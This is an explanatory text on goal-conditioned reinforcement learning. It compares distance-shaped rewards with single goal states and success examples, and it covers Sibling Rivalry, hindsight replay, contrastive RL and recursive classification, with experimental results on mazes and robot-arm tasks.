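This settles which policy is best only if the agent can reach the goal reliably. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends 5 metres away averages −2, which is worse than always parking a metre short. An agent early in training is never reliable, so parking nearby can score higher than a promising but clumsy attempt at the real route.

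Trott and colleagues illustrate this failure with a distorted circular track. The agent moves along it for five steps and is then rewarded for how close it is to the goal. At one point, the trap, the track passes fairly close to the goal, but the agent has to move away before it can get any closer. Early in training the agent's final positions are scattered. Those nearest the trap score higher than their neighbours on both sides, so each update makes them more likely. Soon nearly all attempts end at the trap, and the agent no longer makes any from which it could learn to get closer to the goal.

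Potential-based rewards don't remove this kind of trap. In one maze in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the agent's reward at each step is the reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal, which is almost a potential-based reward. The agent must first move away from the goal, and because this loses reward, it creates a local optimum that is difficult to escape. The same happens in the wall example if the agent is rewarded for reducing its distance. A's total is 3.1 and B's is 2, so A correctly ranks higher. But A's first step loses 2 points while B's gains 2, and an agent that has never finished A's route has only the loss to learn from.

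Distance can also give the agent no guidance. The distance between the lid and the box stays the same until the arm touches the lid. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for systems in which an action's effect is proportional to its size. If the distance changes almost entirely along directions that the agent's actions cannot directly affect, the direction toward the goal is uninformative, but the direction toward a well-chosen intermediate state can still help. In the lid example, the gripper might be around the lid in that intermediate state.

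### Sending two attempts at once

On the bent track the location of the trap is obvious, so Trott and colleagues could mark it by hand as an "anti-goal", a state to avoid. For any attempt that fails, the reward becomes

$$r' = \min\big[0,\; -d(s_T,g) + d(s_T,\bar g)\big]$$

where $\bar g$ is the anti-goal. The agent still loses points for being far from the goal, but it gains points for being far from the trap. The cap at 0 ensures that fleeing the trap can never pay as well as success, which still earns 1. With this reward the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

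In a real maze nobody knows in advance where the traps are, and a badly placed anti-goal could create new ones. Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates their location from the agent's own behaviour:

1. The agent attempts the task twice with the same policy, the same starting state and the same goal. The attempts differ because the policy chooses its actions partly at random.
2. Each attempt receives the reward $r'$, with the final state of the other attempt as its anti-goal.
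3. The algorithm always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal, or if the two ended within a distance ε of each other.
4. After collecting several such pairs, an ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

The other attempt serves as the anti-goal because ordinary training would make the farther attempt more like the closer one, so the place where the closer attempt ended is a good guess at where the policy is about to get stuck. With the anti-goal, the farther attempt can score higher by ending away from the closer one, even if that leaves it farther from the goal. Suppose the closer attempt ended 3 metres from the goal. If the farther attempt ended 3.2 metres from the goal and half a metre from the closer one, its reward is −3.2 + 0.5 = −2.7. If it ended 5 metres from the goal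 but 4 metres from the closer one, its reward is −5 + 4 = −1.

It also matters that the closer attempt is left out of learning. In the second case, that attempt is 3 metres from the goal and 4 metres from its sibling, so its reward would be 0, and learning from it would pull the policy back to the corner.

This extra guidance fades as the agent improves, without a preset schedule. Once the policy usually succeeds, the sibling usually ends at the goal, so the anti-goal and the goal are nearly the same place. The two distances in $r'$ then cancel, to within the tolerance $\delta$, wherever the attempt being scored ended. A failure earns about 0 and a success earns 1, as under the sparse reward. Trott and colleagues therefore describe the method as preserving the optimal policies of the sparse task. Their argument for how it escapes traps during training is less firm, because they call their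 formal account a hypothesis and support it with experiments.

### Two mazes and a grid of pixels

The main experiments used two mazes. In the point maze, a dot moves around a ten-by-ten grid with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent knows its own coordinates and the goal's but cannot see the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. One network chooses a nearby point to walk to and another moves the legs. Trott and colleagues trained the second network the same way throughout.

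The experiments compared Sibling Rivalry with the plain distance reward and with two methods that use only the sparse reward from the task. One was hindsight replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the places they reached as goals. The other was curiosity, which adds an exploration bonus for unpredictable situations. The table shows how many of each method's five runs found the goal.

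| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hindsight replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Curiosity bonus | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With the plain distance reward, the agent in the point maze always learned to take a corridor along the top, which ends near the goal but doesn't connect to it. There were only five runs per maze, but the agent failed in all ten runs across two mazes, which is hard to attribute to chance. The difference between hindsight replay and curiosity, however, could easily be due to chance.

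A trap can arise even when the agent never has to move away from the goal. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and had to reproduce a given picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, so a perfect agent would reduce it with every pixel it switched. But an untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random, and most of those switches increase the distance. With the distance reward, the agent soon learned to leave all pixels alone and never made progress. Similarly, in a building task in the video game Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned both tasks.

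Trott and colleagues say their method needs no further reward engineering. This is true of the reward formula, but someone still has to choose ε. In the point maze, they tried every whole number from 0 to 10. When ε was too small, the algorithm discarded most of the closer attempts, and the agent explored widely but made little progress. When it was too large, the agent ended up in the top corridor again. In a longer U-shaped maze, where nearly every point is farther from the goal than the trap is, only a careful choice of ε gave good results. Fewer values of ε work when the distance measure is a poor fit for the maze's layout.

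*Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) provides some evidence from outside the original experiments. It trains agents to reach many different parts of a maze without giving them a task, and it found Sibling Rivalry crucial in a maze with narrow bottlenecks. For other skills, Sibling Rivalry was convenient but not necessary.

Later work has also tried to help agents avoid poor solutions without changing the distance reward. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) tested a modified learner in mazes with a straight-line distance reward and found that it avoided several dead ends and reached the target area. In *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, Yan and colleagues (2026) force the agent to keep some randomness in its actions until it performs well, so that it can't commit to a poor solution too early. They report more efficient and stable learning on a range of robot tasks, but still describe dense rewards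 with pronounced local optima as a problem that needs solutions.

### The same mazes without a distance reward

The middle rows of the table matter as much to the argument against shaping as the first. Neither hindsight replay nor curiosity receives a reward for closeness, so they have no special incentive to enter the top corridor. They still missed the goal in eight of ten runs in the point maze, and another method that rewards novelty never found it there. In the ant maze, the three successful runs of hindsight replay did not reach high performance.

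Trott and colleagues also tested plain corridors of different lengths, with the agent at one end and the goal at the other, so that walking toward the goal was always right. Sibling Rivalry, which keeps the distance signal, quickly solved every corridor. Hindsight replay and curiosity failed in the longest one because they lacked that guidance, even though it had no traps.

Hindsight replay quickly learned the pixel-grid task, on which the plain distance reward had failed completely. Its failed attempts still produced pictures, from which it could learn how to produce others. In the mazes, by contrast, the places it reached by accident were mostly near the start and taught it little about the far end. Trott and colleagues deliberately placed every goal in the ant maze at the far end, which made learning harder. They note that the task becomes considerably easier when training also includes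 goals along the way.

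## How agents learn from goal states and success examples

An agent that gets no reward for being close to the goal still has to learn which actions bring it closer. Hindsight replay did this on the pixel grid but mostly failed in the mazes, and newer algorithms use different methods. They all maximise roughly the same quantity, an ordinary sparse reward. As with any discounted reward, a fast, risky route can score higher than a slow, safe one.

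### The chance of being at the goal when the episode stops

In the lid experiment, the objective was the discounted share of time that the agent spends in the goal state. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) interpret this share more intuitively as the probability that the agent is in the goal state when the episode stops, if the episode stops with probability 1 − γ before every step. The two are equal because such an episode lasts exactly $t$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is the weight that the objective gives to step $t$. An episode lasts nine steps on average at γ = 0.9 and 99 steps at γ = 0.99.

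For discrete states, the equivalence with a reward of 1 in the goal state $s^*$ and 0 elsewhere takes one line to show. The average reward at step $t$ is just the probability of being in the goal state at that step, so the expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t=s^*]\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p^{\pi}_t(s_t=s^*)=\frac{\rho^{\pi}(s^*)}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so the two objectives rank policies in the same order. In the task with the states far, near and goal, an agent that goes straight to the goal arrives after two steps and stays there. At γ = 0.9, the probability that it is at the goal when the episode stops is 0.81, and its return is 8.1.

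This reward has no terms to weigh against each other, so the only number left for the designer to choose is γ.

With continuous positions, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out in *C-Learning*, an exact-match reward gives every policy a return of zero if there is any randomness in the robot's movements. The designer can count any state within a small distance ε of the goal as a success, or use a probability density as the reward. With $g$ for the goal, the density version is

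$$r_g(s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\,p(s_{t+1}=g\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Researchers use this reward in proofs but don't compute it during training, because that would require an exact model of how the world responds to each action. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that under this reward the Q-function, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, equals the probability density of being at the goal when the episode stops. An algorithm that can estimate such probabilities from recorded experience can therefore learn a critic without receiving a reward. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses the same reward, and *PRTS* (2026) builds on the same equality.

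### When a risky shortcut scores higher

The objective simplifies if the agent stays in the goal once it arrives. An agent that arrives at step $T$ is there at the end if the episode lasts at least $T$ steps, which happens with probability $\gamma^T$. The value of a policy is therefore the average of $\gamma^T$ over all attempts, with 0 for attempts that never arrive.

Suppose the arm can carry the lid to the box in 5 quick steps, but drops it off the table 30% of the time. It can also take 10 slower steps, which always work.

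| Route | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, works 70% of the time | 0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.413 | 0.7 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.666 |
| 10 steps, always works | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 |

At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy drops the lid in three attempts out of ten. The imaginary stopping rule cuts off 65% of the ten-step attempts before they finish, which reduces the expected return more than the drops do. Above a γ of about 0.93, the ten-step policy becomes optimal.

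A picture of a closed box doesn't show how much more slowly the agent should work to avoid dropping the lid. The discount factor γ determines this trade-off, whether or not the designer considered it when choosing γ. Liu and colleagues count γ as part of the problem description, and in this example it clearly is.

Subtracting a point per step until success doesn't change how the two routes rank. Andrychowicz and colleagues use this reward for hindsight replay. An agent that arrives at step $T$ and stays there gets a return of $-(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which increases with $\gamma^T$, so the order stays the same. At their γ of 0.98, the slower route would rank higher, with 0.817 against 0.633.

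The objective also favours staying at the goal over passing through it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that passes through the goal at step 5 and never returns has a value of 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.059. One that takes 20 steps to arrive and then stays has a value of 0.122. This preference suits putting a lid on a box, because the lid should stay there, but it would be wrong for tasks such as hitting a moving target. The objective can also differ from how researchers score success. Liu and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent gets close enough to the goal at any step, even if it then moves away.

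How much γ matters depends on the task. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach and colleagues varied γ for an agent that learned from success examples. Its performance was indistinguishable across values from 0.95 to 0.998, and worse at 0.9 and 0.999. Their tasks may not have had a shortcut for the agent to exploit, and very low or high values of γ can also make learning harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

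### Goal states, partial goals, examples and demonstrations

*Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) uses colour images for both the current state and the goal, so the goal includes the position of the robot arm and anything else in view, whether or not the designer cares about it.

Designers can avoid this by specifying only part of the state. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal as a yes-or-no test on the state. In their robot tasks, a state passes the test if the object is close enough to a target position, and only the object's position counts, wherever the arm ends up. When they measured success, "close enough" meant within 7 centimetres for pushing or lifting a box and within 20 centimetres for sliding a puck across a slippery table. Writing this test, choosing the tolerance and deciding which part of the state matters is far less work than balancing five reward terms, but it still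 takes some knowledge of the task.

When success examples vary, an agent can learn which features of the outcome matter. One task in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* was to clear an object off a table. Eysenbach and colleagues made the examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene and putting the gripper in a random place. The table is empty in every example but the gripper's position varies, so the agent can learn that only the table matters. In another task, the robot learned to reach for a red object whose size changed in every episode, even though it could not change the size and so could never reproduce an example exactly. With only one example, the problem is the same as reaching a single goal state.

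Unlike success examples, demonstrations include the intermediate steps of a task. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave their algorithm random states from expert demonstrations instead of success examples, it failed. This is unsurprising because the algorithm treats every state it receives as an example of a completed task, even a state where the hand is only halfway to the drawer.

### Hindsight replay: failures as successes at other goals

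Hindsight replay is an addition to an existing learning algorithm. The underlying algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Such algorithms usually store past steps in a replay buffer and train a critic on random samples from it. The critic learns by bootstrapping: its estimate for one step should match the reward for that step plus γ times its own estimate for the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues add relabelling to this procedure:

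1. Choose a starting state and a goal, and run the policy with some randomness in its actions. Store each step with the goal and the reward, which is 0 if the step meets the goal and −1 otherwise.
2. After the episode, pick one or more states that the agent reached. Store every step again with each of these as the goal, and recompute the rewards to match.
3. Draw a random batch from the buffer. Update the critic by bootstrapping and move the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly. Then start again.

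The second step works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A push that moves the box ten centimetres left does so whatever goal the agent had.

For example, the row might have four switches, all off, with the target 1111. The agent flips the second switch, the third, the second again and then the fourth, so the row goes through 0100, 0110 and 0010 and ends at 0011. Every step earns −1, so the agent can't learn from these rewards which switch to flip. But if the algorithm replays the episode with 0011 as the goal, the last step earns 0, and the critic learns that flipping the fourth switch gets the row from 0010 to 0011. Bootstrapping then passes this information back to the earlier steps.

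After many such episodes, a neural network can learn to flip any switch that differs from the target, and can apply this general rule to targets it has never reached. The standard algorithm managed thirteen switches without relabelling and easily solved the task with fifty once relabelling was added, even though fifty switches have about a quadrillion patterns.

Switches are close to an ideal case because, unlike in the mazes, the same rule works for every goal.

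The choice of replacement goals also matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the last state of the episode with random states from later in the same episode, from anywhere in the episode, and from all of training. Later states from the same episode worked best, with four or eight extra goals for each step, and only with these did the agent solve the sliding task almost perfectly. Performance dropped with more than eight because too little of the data in the buffer still had the original goal.

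The underlying algorithm solved none of the pushing, sliding and lifting tasks without relabelling, but succeeded in nearly all attempts with it. An exploration bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress, but only on sliding. For lifting, the researchers also recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes from there. They later found this unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table and some in the air. The agent also learned faster with varied goals, even when only one of them mattered. A designer with a single goal in mind may therefore still have to supply some easier ones.

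Relabelling also has a statistical flaw. Suppose a shot is equally likely to send a puck left or right. Whenever the algorithm replays the shot with the puck's actual destination as the goal, the shot looks like a success. A critic trained only on these replays would rate the shot as a reliable way to send the puck left and also as a reliable way to send it right. Replaying the shot with other goals partly corrects this error, but how much depends on the mix of goals.

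Eysenbach and colleagues analyse this mixture in *C-Learning*. They argue that it is unclear what quantity a critic estimates when it is trained by relabelling, if states are continuous and the reward requires an exact match. They study a version that uses the next state as the goal in some replays and a random state in the rest. They predict from theory that the best share of random goals is (1 + γ)/2, or 95% at γ = 0.9, and the best share in a small simulated world was very close to this. Shares that were too high or too low gave worse predictions than treating all future states as equally likely. A tolerance around the goal, such as the one in the robot tasks, makes the intended quantity well defined, but lucky shots can still mislead the critic.

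### Contrastive learning: real futures against random ones

The comparison with random states can serve as a complete learning method. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues call it contrastive reinforcement learning, and it needs no reward and no test for success. One round goes as follows:

1. Run the policy toward some goal and store the episode.
2. Pick a stored state and the action that the agent took there. Draw a random number of steps from the stopping rule above, and look up the state that many steps later in the same episode. This is a real future of that state and action.
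3. For comparison, take the futures of other states and actions in the batch.
4. Adjust the critic so that it gives the real future a high score and the others low scores.
5. Adjust the policy so that, for a given goal, it prefers actions for which the critic gives that goal a high score.

The critic consists of two neural networks. One, written $\phi$, converts a state and an action into a list of numbers. The other, $\psi$, converts a possible future state into a list of the same length. The score is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

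$$f(s,a,s_f)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f)$$

Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

$$\log\sigma\big(f(s,a,s_f^{+})\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,s_f^{-}))\big)$$

where $s_f^{+}$ is the real future, $s_f^{-}$ is a random one, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts a score into a probability. The first term is largest when the critic is sure that the real future is real, and the second when it is sure that the random one isn't.

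If a perfect classifier sees equal numbers of real and random futures, the odds it gives for "real" equal the ratio of how often the state turns up in each group. With the best possible critic, therefore,

$$e^{f(s,a,g)}=\frac{p(s_f=g\mid s,a)}{p(s_f=g)}$$

The numerator is the probability of being at the goal when the episode stops, which is the Q-function described earlier. The denominator is how common the goal is among all recorded futures. The denominator does not depend on the action, so the agent can ignore it when choosing what to do.

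For example, suppose the box is closed in 1% of all recorded futures. It is closed in 2% of futures after the arm grips the lid in a certain position, and in 0.5% after the arm pushes it. The odds are 2 for gripping and 0.5 for pushing, which give scores of about 0.69 and −0.69, so the policy learns to grip. The puck no longer causes a problem either, because half of the real futures have it on the left and half on the right, and the critic compares these shares with how often each happens in general.

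Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues present their result, roughly, as showing that relabelling is an algorithm in itself, not just a trick to add to another algorithm, as people had treated it. They compared their method with hindsight replay, imitation of relabelled episodes, and a method that models future states directly, running each five times. Only their method solved the hardest robot task, moving an object from one bin to another, when given full state information. With only camera images, it succeeded less than half the time on that task, but the other methods made no progress. The method that models future states did best at steering a four-legged robot through a maze, probably because the goal was only two coordinates.

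The theory is weaker than these results. The critic learns what tended to follow an action while the agent was pursuing many different goals, which may differ from what would follow if it pursued one particular goal. To prove that the method improves its policy, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues add a filter that discards a stretch of experience if its probability under the original goal differs too much from its probability under the goal it reached. With a filter threshold of ε, one round of training can lower the return by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 19.8, but the highest possible return under their reward is 1. For that γ, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. The filter sometimes made performance worse and was not used in the main experiments.

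Liu and colleagues used a closely related method for the lid. Their critic is trained to pick the real future out of a batch of candidates by scoring each one. Adding the same amount to every score for a particular state and action doesn't change which candidate wins, but it can change which action looks best. A small penalty on the overall size of the scores prevents this problem.

Their main change is to always send the agent toward the one goal that matters when it collects experience, so people need to supply only that goal. Earlier versions sent the agent toward a range of easy and hard goals that people had chosen. During updates, the policy still trains on many goals, which the algorithm draws from the states the agent has visited and stored in its replay buffer. When they trained the policy only on the single goal, it performed worse.

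### Classifying success one step ahead

Contrastive learning needs a single goal state, which two hundred examples of an open drawer don't provide. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach and colleagues propose an algorithm for this case called recursive classification of examples. It learns one policy for a single task, without relabelling goals.

The algorithm trains a classifier $C(s,a)$, designed so that its odds, $C/(1-C)$, equal the probability that the task is in a solved state when the episode stops. This means $C = 1/2$ when success is certain. The classifier could be trained on actions that led to success and actions that didn't, but at the start of training the agent may not have succeeded even once.

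Instead, the algorithm breaks future success into two parts. The probability of success when the episode stops is 1 − γ times the probability that the current state already counts as success, plus γ times the probability of future success as seen from the next step. The examples provide information about the first part, and the classifier itself can estimate the second. This leads to an objective that the classifier maximises:

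$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\big[\log C(s^*,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\big[\gamma w\log C(s,a)+\log(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

Here $s^*$ is a success example, paired with an action from the current policy, and $(s,a,s')$ is a step from the replay buffer. The weight $w$ is the classifier's own odds at the next step, averaged over the action $a'$ that the policy would take there:

$$w=\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

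The term with $\log C(s^*,a)$ raises the classifier's output at the success examples, and the term with $\log(1-C(s,a))$ lowers it at every step the agent has recorded. On their own, these two terms would only teach the classifier to recognise success once it has happened. The term with $\gamma w$ also raises the output at recorded steps, by more when the next step looks more promising, so high values spread backwards from the examples to the states that lead to them.

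For a recorded step away from any example, the output that maximises the objective is $C=\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$, which makes the odds γ times those at the next step. Suppose success is certain once the agent reaches a solved state and stays there, so the odds there are 1. At γ = 0.9, the odds are 0.9 one step earlier, 0.81 two steps earlier and 0.73 three steps earlier. These are the same values of $\gamma^T$ as in the route example, so learning from success examples is also biased toward fast routes.

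Each round of the algorithm runs the policy, samples success examples and recorded steps, updates the classifier, and then moves the policy toward actions with a higher $C$. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the updates converge when each state-action pair has its own table entry, assuming the user visited states as often as the agent did. They also show that the method maximises an implicit reward, (1 − γ) times the probability that a state counts as success, without calculating that reward. In a simple navigation task, the classifier's output started almost uniform and later became much higher near the success examples.

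The odds are not reliable as literal probabilities. The full derivation multiplies the examples' term by the share of the user's time in which the task was solved. Nobody knows this constant, so the final objective leaves it out, which scales all the odds by the same factor and doesn't change which action is best. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that the trained classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well. To look further ahead, they averaged the one-step estimate with one from ten steps later, which substantially improved learning on two of the three tasks where they tested it.

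The main experiments provided 200 success examples for each of seven simulated tasks. Most of the competing methods first learn a reward function from the examples and then train an agent to maximise it. Recursive classification did better than these methods on every task, and it learned to move an object between bins and to hammer in a nail, two tasks on which the others made no progress. It achieved comparable results with fewer examples on some tasks, using 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening a drawer.

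For five of these tasks, though, the examples showed the agent where its gripper should end up as well as what the finished job looks like. The gripper was holding the lid's handle in the lid task, and touching or holding the object in the other four. An agent that saw only closed boxes, with the arm in random positions, might find the lid task harder to learn.

This method still has trouble with camera images. Using images, it learned to reach for objects and to clear the table, but it and all its competitors failed on image versions of the seven main tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping is the cause, since training a classifier on its own predictions is hard when each observation contains thousands of pixels.

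## Experiments that compare a single goal with a hand-written reward

Hindsight replay and contrastive learning show that agents can learn from goals, but not that a goal works better than a hand-written reward. Testing that requires training the same algorithm once with each objective and changing nothing else. Many published comparisons also change the algorithm, partly because some algorithms built for goals, such as contrastive learning, cannot use a hand-written reward. When a contrastive agent outperforms an ordinary agent trained with a dense reward, the cause may be the goal or the algorithm.

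### The same robot arm with two kinds of reward

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a test that does hold the algorithm fixed. On their pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, the simulated arm learned with a standard algorithm called DDPG, either alone or with hindsight replay. They replaced the binary reward, which only separates success from failure, with rewards of the form

$$r=\lambda\,|g-s_{\text{object}}|^p-|g-s'_{\text{object}}|^p$$

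Here $g$ is the target, $s_{\text{object}}$ and $s'_{\text{object}}$ are the object's positions before and after the action, and λ and $p$ are numbers varied in the experiments. With λ = 0, the agent is penalized for the object's remaining distance from the target. With λ = 1, the reward is positive when an action brings the object closer and negative when it moves the object away.

| Algorithm | Binary reward | Shaped rewards |
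|---|---|---|
| DDPG alone | Solves none of the three tasks | Solves none |
| DDPG with hindsight replay | Solves all three almost perfectly | Solves none |

In the bottom row, only the objective changes, and the binary reward wins completely. The top row shows that this advantage depends on using an algorithm that can learn from the binary reward. Plain DDPG failed even with hints about distance.

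The family of rewards contains fewer different objectives than it seems to. Let $d_t$ be the distance at step $t$, raised to the power $p$. Over a long episode the shaped return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\lambda d_t-d_{t+1}\right)=\lambda d_0-(1-\lambda\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}d_t$$

The agent can't change its starting distance $d_0$, so for any λ below 1/γ, the best policy minimizes the discounted sum of distances. At the γ of 0.98 used in these experiments, raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the differences between policies fifty times smaller but doesn't change how the policies rank. So λ can affect how easily the agent learns, but only $p$ affects which policy is best.

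Of the shaped rewards, the negative squared distance worked best, but agents trained with it still did not solve any task. Andrychowicz and colleagues also rescaled the distances to match the range of the binary reward, clipped large distances, and added a term that drew the gripper toward the object, but none of these changes led to successful training.

They suggest two explanations. One is that the shaped reward differs greatly from the test of success, which is only whether the object ends up within some radius of the target. Under the squared distance, for example, an arm that pushes a box from 30 centimetres to 8 centimetres away from the target removes 93% of the penalty but fails the test, because the limit for pushing is 7 centimetres. Pushing the box one centimetre further would add little reward, although it would make the attempt a success.

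The other explanation is that penalties for clumsy pushes discouraged exploration, which would explain why the arm learned to leave the box alone in some runs. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed.

They conclude only that shaping without knowledge of the task does not work well, "at least in the simple forms we have tried", and note that successful work on hard manipulation tasks had used more complicated rewards. They also grant that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, though finding it may take about as much work as programming the behaviour directly. A distance reward does solve their own puzzle with a row of switches.

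The experiment is also limited because its shaped rewards replaced the binary reward, so agents trained on them received no specific reward for success. A potential-based reward is added to the reward for success. The experiment is therefore good evidence against replacing the success reward with one based on distance, but it provides much less evidence about adding a distance-based reward to the success reward.

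### Comparisons that keep a reward for success

Later experiments have often left the reward for success in place. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated arm with two joints that had to bring its fingertip to a target and keep it there. They trained one algorithm, soft actor-critic or SAC, with the same settings on three versions of the task and ran each version 30 times:

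- In the guiding version, the agent received 1 at every step inside the target and minus its distance at every step outside.
- In the contact version, it received 1 inside the target and 0 outside.
- In the minimum-time version, it received −1 at every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped, which ended the episode.

The agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. They learned slowest in the minimum-time version, where learning also varied most between runs. After training, however, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others when the target was large and about twice as fast when it was small. They also stayed inside it longer. With the small target, they even earned more guiding reward than the agents trained on that reward.

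Vasan and colleagues read this result as support for the claim that hints lead to inferior solutions, but the minimum-time version changes more than the reward. Its episodes end on success, while the other two always run for 1,000 steps, and only its agents had to learn to stop at the target. The guiding and contact versions differ only in the reward. Of these two, the guiding reward led to faster learning, but the contact policies did as well or slightly better when judged by the contact reward. The guidance reduced final quality only slightly, if at all, so much of the minimum-time advantage may come from the way its episodes end.

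Smaller comparisons that keep the algorithm fixed give mixed results. In *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025), the widely used algorithm PPO could learn a simulated manipulation task with dense rewards but fail on the same task with sparse ones. *Trajectory Planning of Robotic Manipulator in Dynamic Environment Exploiting DRL* (2024) reports the reverse for a robotic arm trained with DDPG. The arm succeeded in 94% of attempts with a sparse reward and 36% with a dense one. With an obstacle, those rates were 72% and 16%.

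Whether a dense or a sparse reward works better sometimes depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Real-time Dexterous Telemanipulation with an End-Effect-Oriented Learning-based Approach* (2024), a robot hand had to make an object follow a moving target. When the target swung smoothly, the policy with the dense reward tracked it more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.004 compared with 0.009 for the policy with the sparse reward, but it responded more slowly and used more energy. When the target jumped, the policy with the sparse reward was more accurate. The dense version also had a stricter tolerance for success, so the reward was not the only difference between the two.

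A dense reward can also change how algorithms compare. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) presents a method that beat an established one on robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards. When the established method instead received the negative distance to the target as its reward on two of these tasks, the gap shrank by a factor of 3.6. Much of the new method's advantage therefore came from handling sparse rewards better.

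*DenseReward* (2026) tests a progress signal that comes from a trained model instead of a hand-written formula. PPO received this signal in addition to the simulator's success reward, and a scaling factor kept the signal's total over an episode comparable in size to that reward. The robot policy performed at least as well as it did with the success reward alone. It had already learned from demonstrations, so it probably needed less help with exploration than an untrained policy would. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, too, the agent received 100 points for reaching the target orientation whether or not it also received dense rewards. Neither study found lasting harm from adding dense rewards to a reward for success.

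### One goal state against a benchmark's own reward

An agent can succeed by accident early in training on most of the tasks in these comparisons. Liu and colleagues chose four tasks where this practically never happens. In three of them, a simulated arm had to put the lid on the box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a narrow hole. In the fourth, a dot had to find its way through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 75 million steps on any of the arm tasks, or in 40 million steps in the maze.

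Their agent received one goal state per task and learned by contrastive learning. They trained it five times on each task. On average, the first success came after these numbers of attempts:

| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on box | 3,197 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Block into other bin | 9,329 |
| Peg into hole | 15,895 |

The arm eventually learned its task in every run, but not always with the same solution. On the block task, one run produced a policy that pushes the block against the wall of the bin and flicks it across, and another produced a policy that lifts the block and drops it gently. A third policy did either, depending on where the block started. A bonus for gripping the block would probably have kept the arm from learning the flick, which could be useful for a sturdy block but might damage a fragile one.

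Liu and colleagues also trained SAC with a dense reward. For the three arm tasks they used the reward function from Meta-World, the benchmark that includes these tasks, and for the maze they used the distance to the goal. This agent rarely reached the goal. To check that the program worked, they plotted the agent's reward. It rose during training, so the agent was getting better at its training objective even though it rarely completed the task.

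Critics of shaping predict this failure, but the experiment can't show that the reward caused it. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work had solved these tasks with the help of dense rewards, citing the paper that introduced Meta-World, so the same kind of reward can evidently lead to success under other training conditions. A rising curve is compatible with an agent stuck in a local optimum, and also with a reward that is highest for some behaviour that leaves the task unfinished.

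The other baselines make the objective look less important still:

| Algorithm | What it received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Reward of 1 near the goal | Rarely reached the goal |
| SAC with hindsight replay | Reward of 1 near the goal | Rarely reached the goal |
| SAC | Dense reward | Rarely reached the goal |
| RIS, which sets itself subgoals | Reward of 1 near the goal | Some success, in the maze only |
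| Contrastive learning | One goal state | Solved the arm tasks and the maze |

SAC did badly with both dense and sparse rewards, so there is no sign that a dense reward is worse when the algorithm is held fixed. Hindsight replay and contrastive learning have almost the same objective, but only contrastive learning worked. Liu and colleagues themselves present the baselines as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters.

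The result reversed when Liu and colleagues replaced the contrastive critic's two networks with a single one that takes the state, action and goal together. With this critic, the agent did worse when it always pursued the hard goal than when it practised on goals of different difficulty. The larger network needed more memory, so they also cut the batch size from 256 to 32. This may explain some of the drop in performance, because a smaller batch leaves fewer random futures to compare with the real one.

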